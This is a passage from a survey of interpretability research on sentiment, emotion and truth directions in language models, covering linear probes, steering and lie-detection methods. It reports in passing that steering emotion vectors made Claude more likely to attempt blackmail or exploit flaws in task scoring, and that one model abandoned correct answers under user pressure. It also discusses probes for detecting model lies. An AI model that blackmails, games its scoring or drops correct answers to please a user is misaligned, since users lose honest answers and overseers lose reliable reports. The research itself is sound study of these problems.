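In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) fitted 12 kinds of sentiment classifier at every layer of three post-trained models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. On three sets of film reviews, the best classifiers reached about 90% accuracy in the middle layers of all three models. Two of the three best methods were linear, so curved boundaries improved accuracy little. The last token was not consistently the best place to read sentiment, which fits the summarization finding. Six emotions, including joy and anger, were easier to detect in early layers.

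This refitting succeeded, but film reviews are an easy test. Radford and colleagues cite a 2014 classifier that used only words and short phrases and scored 91.87% on IMDB, so a probe that scores 90% could be detecting little more than vocabulary.

*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) controlled the content of the texts more tightly. GPT-4o wrote 3,536 short texts about 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. For each event, it described a good and a bad outcome in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers). Du and colleagues subtracted the activation for each negative text from that for its positive counterpart, and averaged the differences to get a shared sentiment direction.

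In post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, this direction generalized well to new events. Its median cosine similarity with the average difference for the new events was 0.95–0.98. But it accounted for only 17–30% of the squared length of a typical individual pair's difference, and removing it left 83–91% of the length. (Removing a direction with 19% of the squared length leaves 81% of the squared length, which is √0.81, or 90%, of the length.) The averages agree closely because whatever is peculiar to one event tends to cancel out when the differences are averaged.

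Some of the remainder is systematic. With the shared direction removed, the difference between a positive text and its negative twin still predicted which of the four tones the pair was in, with accuracy 11–36 percentage points above the 95th percentile of runs with shuffled labels. For audience, the margin was 5–33 points. Erasing the three dimensions that best captured tone roughly halved the measures of tone, while erasing three random dimensions had almost no effect.

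Du and colleagues also steered Llama from one tone to another. GPT-4o chose the steered text as the better example of the target tone in 92.8% of blind comparisons, and 98.7% of the steered texts kept the required good or bad outcome. The steering vectors came from average differences between tones across both positive and negative texts. The results therefore show that tone has its own directions and that steering can change Llama's tone without changing its sentiment, but they don't show that the tone-dependent part of sentiment affects what the model writes.

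### 171 emotions in Claude and Gemma 2

Positive and negative are coarse categories, since fear and sadness are both negative. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) describes their method. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, 12 for each combination of an emotion and one of 100 topics, without naming the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The vector for an emotion is the average over its stories minus the average over all emotions. They then removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues, since these directions should be unrelated to emotion.

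Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and their arousal (how agitated or calm they are). PCA on the 171 vectors recovered something close to these two dimensions. The first component explained about 27% of the variation and correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81. The second explained about 14% and correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.66. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering with the vectors changed Claude's preferences and made it more likely to attempt blackmail or to exploit flaws in how a task was scored.

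Outsiders cannot inspect Claude's activations, so Hollowell repeated the geometric part of the study on the base version of Gemma-2-27B. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude write the same number of new ones from the same prompt. The first component explained 26.7% of the variation and had a correlation of 0.72 with valence, while the second explained 13.4% and had a correlation of 0.67 with arousal. Only 45 of the emotions have ratings in the 1977 survey that both studies used, so the 95% interval for the valence correlation is wide, from 0.54 to 0.85. It includes the correlation found for Claude.

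Hollowell nonetheless counts only valence as replicated. The second component matched arousal in the later layers when all 171 emotions were used, but the median correlation fell to 0.43 for random subsets of 27. This may explain why another group, which used 27 emotions in three post-trained models, found valence but no single component for arousal.

Hollowell also repeated the procedure with Gemma's token vectors before any layer had processed them. "Afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine similarity of 0.96. The first component had a correlation of 0.48 with valence, but the correlation for arousal was only 0.18. Much of the positive–negative axis therefore comes from which words appear in the stories (static word embeddings can also classify emotions), while the arousal axis appears mostly in the later layers.

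The finer distinctions were less stable. When Hollowell sorted the vectors into ten groups, the joy, anger and fear groups resembled those in Claude, but about a third of the assignments changed with the random starting point. On 47,274 documents from other sources, eight of the ten vectors in the joy family scored highest on the same token. About half of the 171 vectors scored highest on a numeral, punctuation mark, space or function word. In the 148 top-scoring documents that contained the emotion's name, the highest score was on the name only nine times.

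These peaks could be further examples of summarization, but random directions also peaked on such tokens 66% of the time. Deciding between the two explanations would require an intervention, which Hollowell did not perform. The study shows that Gemma, a base model from another developer, has a similar arrangement of emotions when it reads Claude's fiction, but it doesn't show that Gemma uses that arrangement.

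### The same emotions in twelve models

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared 21 emotions in base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, SmolLM2 1.7B (from Hugging Face), Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 1B. Jeong gave every model the same short passages about people feeling each emotion. Because the models' activation spaces have different dimensions, Jeong ranked the 210 pairs of emotions within each model by the cosine similarity of their vectors, then checked whether the order was the same across models.

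Without Gemma, rank correlations between post-trained models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. The highest was between the two Llama generations. Correlations between base and post-trained versions of the same model were 0.92–0.985, so post-training barely changed the arrangement. However, all the models processed the same passages, and Hollowell's result for starting vectors suggests that shared wording could produce part of this agreement.

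The base version of Gemma 3 1B had correlations of only 0.17–0.25 with the other models and 0.19 with its own post-trained version, while the post-trained version had correlations of 0.53–0.63 with the other models. Jeong doubts that the low correlations mean the base model represents emotion differently. Its activations for unrelated neutral sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.997, so they all point in nearly the same direction and small errors can obscure the differences between emotions. The base model was also numerically unstable in its deeper half at the precision Jeong used.

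Models with similar emotion geometry still behaved differently. The rankings of emotion pairs in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 had a correlation of 0.81, but under pressure from a user, Qwen2.5 abandoned a correct answer in 80% of test scenarios and Llama 3.2 in 20%.

The extraction method mattered more than the choice of model. Jeong compared vectors from passages a model had read with vectors from stories it had written. The correlation was 0.09 in Mistral and 0.36 in Llama 3.1, far below the agreement between different models that read the same passages. Among vectors from self-written stories, changing eight details at once, including the prompts, the layer and the token position, reduced the correlation to 0.02–0.03. Storing the weights at lower precision also changed how the emotions were arranged, and the correlation between the two precisions was 0.22 in Mistral and 0.53 in Llama. Differences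 in method alone may therefore explain why two studies of different models disagree about emotions.

### Valence at opposite depths

Van der Ben and colleagues varied the text and the model separately. They studied post-trained versions of Apertus-8B, an open model with 32 layers, and Google's Gemma-4-E4B, which has 42. Each model wrote its own set of stories, nine for each of the 171 emotions, and each then read both sets. The table compares their results with the two earlier studies:

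| Model | Author of the stories | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Claude | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma 4 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma 4 | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The first two rows use a single layer chosen in advance, while the others use whichever layer scored highest, which slightly inflates the smaller models' scores. A main positive–negative axis still appears across all four models and all four sets of stories (Claude wrote a separate set for each of the first two rows).

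The depth at which the correlation with valence peaks varies between models. In Apertus, the correlation is near zero through the first half of the network, then rises above 0.60 by layer 21. In Gemma-4-E4B, it peaks at layer 13 or 16, depending on the stories, and collapses around layer 18. In Gemma-2-27B, it was highest in the later layers, so the early peak isn't a trait of the Gemma family. Most concepts have a typical range of depths, but that range also differs between models. The models differ in architecture, training data and post-training, so van der Ben and colleagues could not identify the cause of the difference.

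Gemma-4-E4B may still represent valence despite the collapse. The first component is the direction along which the emotion vectors differ most, so valence can stop being the largest difference and remain easy to read along another direction. The overall arrangement of the emotions changed only gradually through those layers. Hollowell found that a single component can capture only part of the information about arousal. At layer 26 of Gemma-2-27B, the second component alone had a correlation of 0.41 with arousal, but the second and third together reached 0.71. A linear probe for valence at each layer of Gemma-4-E4B would show whether the information is still there.

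The correlations for arousal depended more on which model wrote the stories than on which model processed them. For both models, they were about 0.2 or less with Apertus's stories and above 0.4 with Gemma's. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and contain more physical signs of agitation, though they did not analyse the texts. The small number of stories may also matter. There were nine per emotion, compared with 1,200 in the Claude study, which leaves much more noise in each vector.

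## True and false statements: a direction that separates them

Words like "incredible" reveal the sentiment of a review, but nothing in the wording of "The city of Chicago is in Canada" shows that it is false. A probe that separates true statements from false ones on new topics must therefore use facts the model has learned, unless some other feature of the statements in the dataset correlates with their truth. Much of the dispute about truth directions is about whether the datasets contain such correlations.

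### A search without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a truth direction without labelling any statement as true or false. They wanted a method that could work where people don't know the answer or have labelled it wrongly. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the logical rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1.

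For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", they made one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and recorded the activation for each. The two activations differ because of the last word as well as because of truth. To remove the effect of the word, they subtracted the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No". A linear probe then converts the two activations into probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average of

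(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises pairs that don't add up to 1. The second is needed because a probe could satisfy the first by giving every text a probability of 0.5. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25. The final answer is based on the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 here and means "yes". The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "yes", so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which means that CCS cannot score below 50%.

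Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. When prompts to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations seemed to hold correct answers that the model was not giving. CCS did much worse, at 61.7%, on GPT-J, the only model tested that, like Llama, Gemma and Qwen, predicts each token solely from those before it.

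### Testing on a new topic

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) trained a classifier on labeled statements but tested it on topics it had not seen. The paper argued that predicting text well requires some notion of truth, because a false statement changes what is likely to follow. For example, a writer may follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by calling it an old misconception. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) later showed that a linear truth encoding can arise in a one-layer toy transformer for a similar reason, when true statements tend to appear near other true statements.

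Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They trained a classifier on language model activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. The classifier was a neural network with three hidden layers, so its success does not show that truth is represented linearly. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B. It reached only 54% on activations from BERT, an older and smaller language model, which suggests that the labels could not be predicted from wording alone.

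The classifier's scores also differed from sentence probability. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability thousands of times higher than "The world is round and rotates", but the classifier scored the first at 0.03 and the second at 0.62.

Results were weaker on 245 sentences that OPT itself had written. Accuracy was 56–64% with the usual cut-off of 0.5, because the classifier labelled too many sentences as true. Choosing a new cut-off using some of these sentences raised accuracy on the rest to 65–71%.

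### Simple statements in Llama 2

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, returned to linear probes and chose statements that the models were very likely to understand. They studied Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters with these main datasets:

- Cities: "The city of [city] is in [country]", and the same statements with "not".
- Translations: "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'", again with a negated version.
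- Comparisons: "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", for numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine.
- Combinations: two statements about cities joined by "and" or "or".
- Likely text: passages that make no factual claim and end in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token.

The researchers tried to remove shortcuts from their datasets. The false countries appeared about as often as the true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. In the "and" dataset, each of the two joined statements was true with probability 1/√2, so that half of the combined statements were true. The likely text controlled for probability. True statements about cities tend to be probable text, but true negated statements tend to be improbable, because "France" is the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". In the 70B model, the correlation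 between truth and log probability was 0.85 for cities and −0.63 for their negations.

Marks and Tegmark looked for where a model stores whether a statement is true by giving it two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced the activation at one token and one layer with the corresponding activation from a prompt that named Toronto instead of Chicago, making the statement true. If the swap raised the probability of "TRUE" relative to "FALSE", that activation affected the answer.

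Three groups of activations mattered in the 13B model. The first, at the city's name, probably represented the city. Marks and Tegmark looked for a representation of truth in the second, at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, where the model has processed the whole claim but not the question about it. The third, at the end of the prompt, already encoded the answer. The 70B model showed this pattern for cities but not for translations. The pattern resembles the storage of sentiment at punctuation that Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia.

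### The mass-mean probe

The direction that logistic regression finds tilts away from overlapping features, as the best vector for reading "cat" did in the earlier example, so it may differ from the direction along which the model represents truth.

Marks and Tegmark therefore used the difference in means between true and false statements, θ. If x is a centred activation and σ is the function that logistic regression uses to turn a score into a probability, their mass-mean probe is

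p(x) = σ(θᵀx)

For new statements from the same dataset, they instead used σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x), where Σ is the variation within each class. This matches Sadeghi and Becker's formula with λ = 0. They used the simpler formula for other datasets because Σ may differ there.

Probes generally transferred well in the 13B and 70B models. Logistic regression, mass-mean and CCS probes fitted only to number comparisons, with both "larger" and "smaller", were all more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data improved accuracy, mostly on negated translations. Probes fitted to likely text did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements were improbable, so text probability cannot explain the success of the truth probes.

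### Turning false statements into true ones

Marks and Tegmark next tested whether the models use these directions. They showed a model a Spanish translation, asked whether it was true, and shifted the activations at the end of the statement along a probe's direction. They scaled the shift so that it changed the probe's output for the average false statement to match its output for the average true one.

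They measured the gap between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE". Suppose the average gap is 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones. If the shift raises the gap for false statements to 0.4, it has covered 0.8 of the distance, so the effect is 0.8. An effect of 1 means the model calls the false statements true as confidently as it does the true ones.

| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
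|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Larger and smaller | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
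| Larger and smaller | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the mass-mean direction had far larger effects than the logistic regression direction, although the probes classified the translations about equally well. The direction in the last row, which was fitted to likely text rather than to true and false statements, was nearly as effective as the cities direction at making the 13B model accept false translations. Truth and log probability have a correlation of 0.95 on the translations, so shifting either could produce much the same answer. The same intervention on negated statements would better separate the effect of truth from that of probability. In the 70B model, the likely-text direction was much weaker at turning true statements into false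 ones (0.27, compared with 0.89 or more for the truth directions).

### What changed with size

In the 7B model, activations for comparison statements grouped by surface features, such as whether the sentence contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but the direction for "larger than" was opposite to the direction for "smaller than". In the 70B model, both comparisons shared a direction. Probes transferred better in the larger models. The mass-mean probe did worse than logistic regression and CCS at 7B but performed about as well at the larger sizes.

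Marks and Tegmark concluded that larger models represent more abstract concepts linearly, including something like truth. They tested only three sizes of one model family, so establishing a trend would require measuring truth-probe error across many more models. Within the 13B model, depth had a similar effect to model size. For statements about cities and their negations, the directions separating true from false were opposite in early layers, perpendicular in later layers and aligned in still deeper ones.

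### The objection from negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had already challenged both CCS and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier. Their argument has five steps:

1. Negating a statement reverses its truth value, so a probe that detects truth should also work on negated statements.
2. Probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones.
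3. These probes must therefore detect something that only coincides with truth in the training data.
4. More labelled data will not fully solve this, because researchers can label only fairly uncontroversial statements. Among those, truth coincides with properties such as "commonly believed" or "easy to verify online".
5. Doing without labels does not help either, because other properties satisfy the same rules of logical consistency.

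They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for the first-generation Llama 30B. It was 81–83% accurate on scientific facts but only 37–41% accurate on negated facts. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts to only 53–60%.

The failure shows that these classifiers did not isolate truth, but the model may still have a truth direction that the training data failed to pick out. Accuracy well below 50% is informative, because reversing the classifier's answers would make it better than chance. The extra training was also a weak remedy, because negated statements made up only about 3% of the enlarged dataset and were all about companies.

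CCS failed differently when Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on pairs such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". It reached a low loss but was only 50–57% accurate. In the last layer, its average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, so it had mostly learned to detect "not". Subtracting each group's average gives both groups the same average score on any linear probe, but the reported probe had a hidden layer, which may explain how it could still separate them. Marks and Tegmark's linear CCS probes did better on similar pairs in Llama 2.

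Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that even an accurate probe might not measure a model's beliefs. Someone with an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market can make good forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but those forecasts are not what the uncle believes. The information a probe extracts counts as the model's belief only if the model also uses it. They left open whether models have beliefs, which they considered largely an empirical question.

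### Any feature can be consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe's outputs can be consistent without tracking the truth. For any yes–no property h of the questions, coded as 1 or 0, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters, a probe can output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the CCS loss are zero. The probe's final answer is h, regardless of the correct answer to the question.

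Farquhar and colleagues also proved that, under a version of the loss that treats high and low probabilities symmetrically, any CCS probe can be transformed into one that gives arbitrary answers with the same loss. Neither theorem shows that a linear probe can express the unwanted property or that training will find it. That depends on which features stand out in the activations, so they also ran experiments.

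They tested CCS on film reviews using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, CCS's accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%. Many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting values, instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

A more realistic prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated whether Alice thought the review was positive. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's general views without stating an answer for each text. Almost half of the CCS probes learned Alice's opinion on the texts about companies, where it differed from the correct answer.

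The sentiment of the reviews was still visible in the activations, but less prominent than the added feature. Subtracting the averages removes the most obvious difference between paired texts, but as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out, the next most obvious difference need not be knowledge. This also explains why CCS could work for Marks and Tegmark, who designed their datasets so that little except truth varied.

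The consistency rule may contribute little to CCS's performance. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation that, in Burns and colleagues' experiments, PCA on the differences between paired activations is about 97–98% as effective as CCS.

### One direction for truth and another that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explained the failure on negated statements with two directions. Along the general truth direction, t_G, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other, whether or not they contain "not". Along the polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, the sides switch when the statement is negated. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let q be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Relative to the average for its topic, a statement's activation is then roughly

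τ · t_G + τ · q · t_P

The direction from false to true is therefore t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones.

Suppose t_G and t_P are perpendicular and t_P is twice as long. In the table, the first coordinate is the position along t_G and the second is the position along t_P. The difference in means for the two affirmative statements is (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). For all four statements, it is (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0).

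| Statement | Truth | Position | Score on (2, 4) | Score on (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | False | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | False | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

With a cut-off of zero, the affirmative direction (2, 4) classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. The direction fitted to all four statements classifies them all correctly. A few negated training examples would not be enough to correct the affirmative direction, because if 3% of the training statements were negated, the difference in means would be (2, 3.76), which still misclassifies both negated statements.

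The reversal depends on the relative lengths of the two directions. If they were equally long, the affirmative direction would be (2, 2) and both negated statements would score zero. If t_P were half as long as t_G, the affirmative direction would also separate true negated statements from false ones. These cases match what Marks and Tegmark saw in successive layers of Llama 2 13B, where the directions for cities and their negations changed from opposite to perpendicular to aligned. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the two-dimensional picture depends on the layer chosen.

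The second coordinate in the example is positive for both statements that pair Paris with France, so the polarity-sensitive direction may partly reflect whether two names belong together. Marks and Tegmark called this feature "close association" and had suggested it as the source of the misalignment.

Bürger and colleagues found the two-dimensional subspace in Gemma 7B, Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They reported that their classifier was 94% accurate both on factual statements and on lies that a model had told in 52 realistic scenarios. The lies are a harder test of transfer than a change of topic. These results are evidence that the subspace can be fitted separately in models from three families, but they don't show that the subspaces in different models correspond to each other.

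Truth may also need more than one direction because models may not represent "true" and "false" as opposite ends of one direction. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted separate directions for "is true" and "is false" in 16 models, using probes that also allow for statements that are neither, and found that the two were not exact opposites. However, each probe also had to exclude the "neither" statements. This could shift both directions the same way, even if true and false statements differed along a single line.

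The two-dimensional account answers the objection about negation, but it doesn't solve the problem that truth often coincides with other properties. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Japan" are both true, widely believed and easy to verify, so balancing affirmative and negated statements cannot show which of these properties a probe detects. One way to separate truth from belief is to have a model play a character with false beliefs. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), by von Klinski, Lapuschkin, Bürger and colleagues, reports that many of eight existing probes failed such a test.

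## How far one truth direction carries to other tasks

Researchers developed most truth probes on short factual statements. A stronger claim is that each model has a single direction that tracks truth on every task, so that one probe would work on trivia, arithmetic, summaries and lies. One test of this claim is whether a probe transfers to kinds of task it was not fitted to. A weaker test is whether any single direction works on every task, even if finding it takes examples from all of them. A probe can fail to transfer even if such a direction exists, because many directions usually fit the examples from one task. Probes fitted only to affirmative statements failed to transfer for this reason.

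### Evidence for a shared direction

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first showed that a probe trained on one dataset can do badly on others. They trained a probe on Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It was 82.3% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54.4% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%.

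They then fitted probes to 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which came from three kinds of task left out of training: short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion. The table gives average accuracy, along with two baselines that need no probe:

| Model | Difference in means | Logistic regression | Asking the model | Probability of the answer |
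|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 70.5% | 69.2% | 64.8% | 60.9% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 73.9% | 72.6% | 72.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.1% | 72.2% | 59.1% | 64.3% |

Adding more kinds of task helped, but adding more examples did not. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

The transfer is real but modest. In the 13B model, the better probe beat asking the model directly by 1.2 points. The probes also used more than one direction in the residual stream, because Liu and colleagues joined the outputs of selected attention heads from different layers. Probes on the residual stream were at least three points less accurate. GPT-4 wrote the false answers for several datasets, so a probe could have gained some accuracy by detecting its style.

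Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that how far a truth direction carries to other tasks depends on the model. They fitted probes to affirmative statements on six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama 2 7B, four in each of Llama 2 13B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, five in Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in the post-trained version of the 70B model. The threshold is lenient, since an AUROC of 0.51 would pass.

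Bao and colleagues fitted probes to simple affirmative and negated statements in Llama 3.1 8B, then tested them on exam questions, trivia, questions about a passage, and summaries. The probes generally did better than chance, particularly when the prompt included a few worked examples. Errors in some of those examples made little difference. On the exam questions, these probes even tended to do better than probes fitted to other exam questions.

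In one test, the model wrote 20 answers to each trivia question, and 55.3% of all the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. These figures imply that it accepted about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the wrong ones. The direction carried over only weakly from statements to the model's own answers.

### When the model writes the answer

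The truth of a statement a model reads is different from the correctness of an answer it writes. A model may have the knowledge to recognise a false statement that researchers supply. When a model writes a wrong answer, it has often given that answer a high probability, and its activations may contain no sign that the answer is false. A probe can still predict the error if the activations show that the question is hard or that the model is uncertain.

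In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) studied answers of this kind from base and post-trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Their ten datasets included trivia, mathematics, common-sense reasoning and film reviews. They found that probes worked best at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia in the post-trained Mistral, a probe there had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the response.

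A probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, already reached 0.76. It probably detected how likely the model was to answer correctly, since there was not yet an answer whose truth it could detect.

Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other nine datasets. They scored transfer as the larger of AUROC and 1 minus AUROC, so a reversed direction also counted as a success. Most scores were above 0.5, but few beat a baseline that used only the model's output scores for the answer's tokens. Those that did were mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth". Their result does suggest that earlier evidence of transfer may partly reflect the model's confidence, but tasks could still share a direction even if it predicts correctness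 little better than confidence does.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, compared truth directions across seven datasets of factual, biological, reading and mathematical questions, using answers written by Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 Mini. Probes transferred between sets of factual questions but mostly failed to transfer between other datasets. In Qwen, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the directions for two trivia sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a similarity above 0.7. "Orthogonal" is a strong word for this, since two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

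Even a probe fitted to six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe fitted to the seventh itself. No weighted sum of the other six directions matched the second probe, and neither did a mixture of 16 small neural networks. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' result, although they had 14 kinds of training task.

However, one probe fitted to all seven tasks was only slightly worse than seven separate probes, and so was a probe made by adding the seven separate weight vectors. Qwen therefore has a direction that works on all seven tasks, though this is a weaker claim than saying that a direction fitted to one task works on the others.

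A small example shows why this standard is easy to meet. Suppose that true answers lie at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0) in one task, but at (0, 1) and (0, −1) in another. Every answer in the second task scores zero along the first task's direction. Along the sum of the two directions, (1, 1), every true answer scores 1 and every false one −1, even though the two tasks' directions are perpendicular. Performance on tasks not used to find the direction is therefore better evidence that a model represents truth the same way across tasks.

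### Correctness directions from 50 questions

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found similar geometry with supplied answers. For each of 50 multiple-choice questions, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, then averaged these differences to get a direction. They did this for school science, biology and TruthfulQA in five Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. No pair of directions had a cosine similarity above about 0.31, and most pairs were below 0.17.

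But transfer sometimes worked despite low similarity. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the science and biology directions had a similarity below 0.16, yet choosing biology answers with the science direction was 20.4 points more accurate than choosing the most probable answer. The direction fitted to biology gave no improvement. Armstrong and colleagues had only 10–30 biology questions to fit it to, so the two directions may look unrelated partly because the biology direction is a poor estimate.

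The science direction lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, by 11–27 points in the three smaller models. It raised TruthfulQA scores by 5–13 points, while a direction fitted to TruthfulQA raised them by 38–45. Part of the larger gain may come from features specific to that dataset, since Liu and colleagues' TruthfulQA probe was nearly useless on other data.

Using the science direction to pick the best of five answers a model had written to each trivia question also failed. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for always choosing the best answer. Armstrong and colleagues blame the difference in format, since the model's answers were often full sentences and the training answers were short phrases.

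### Nine tasks at every layer

These studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters. Poulis and colleagues kept the text short and controlled, and changed the number of steps needed to judge it:

| Type | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | One fact | Paris is in France |
| Facts | Negated fact | Paris is not in Australia |
| Facts | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
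| Counting | Two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| Counting | Five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Rome, Munich, Oslo, Bonn, Lima |
| Counting | Six cities, two countries | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Rome, Munich, Athens, Bonn, Lima, Oslo |
| Arithmetic | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Arithmetic | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
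| Arithmetic | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

The false equations were wrong by at most 10, so a rough estimate would not expose them. Poulis and colleagues fitted a logistic regression probe at the last token in every layer of post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers.

From layer 4 onward, a probe for single facts was almost perfect on new facts. On negated facts, the same probe had an AUROC close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, meaning it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. By the middle layers, it worked on both.

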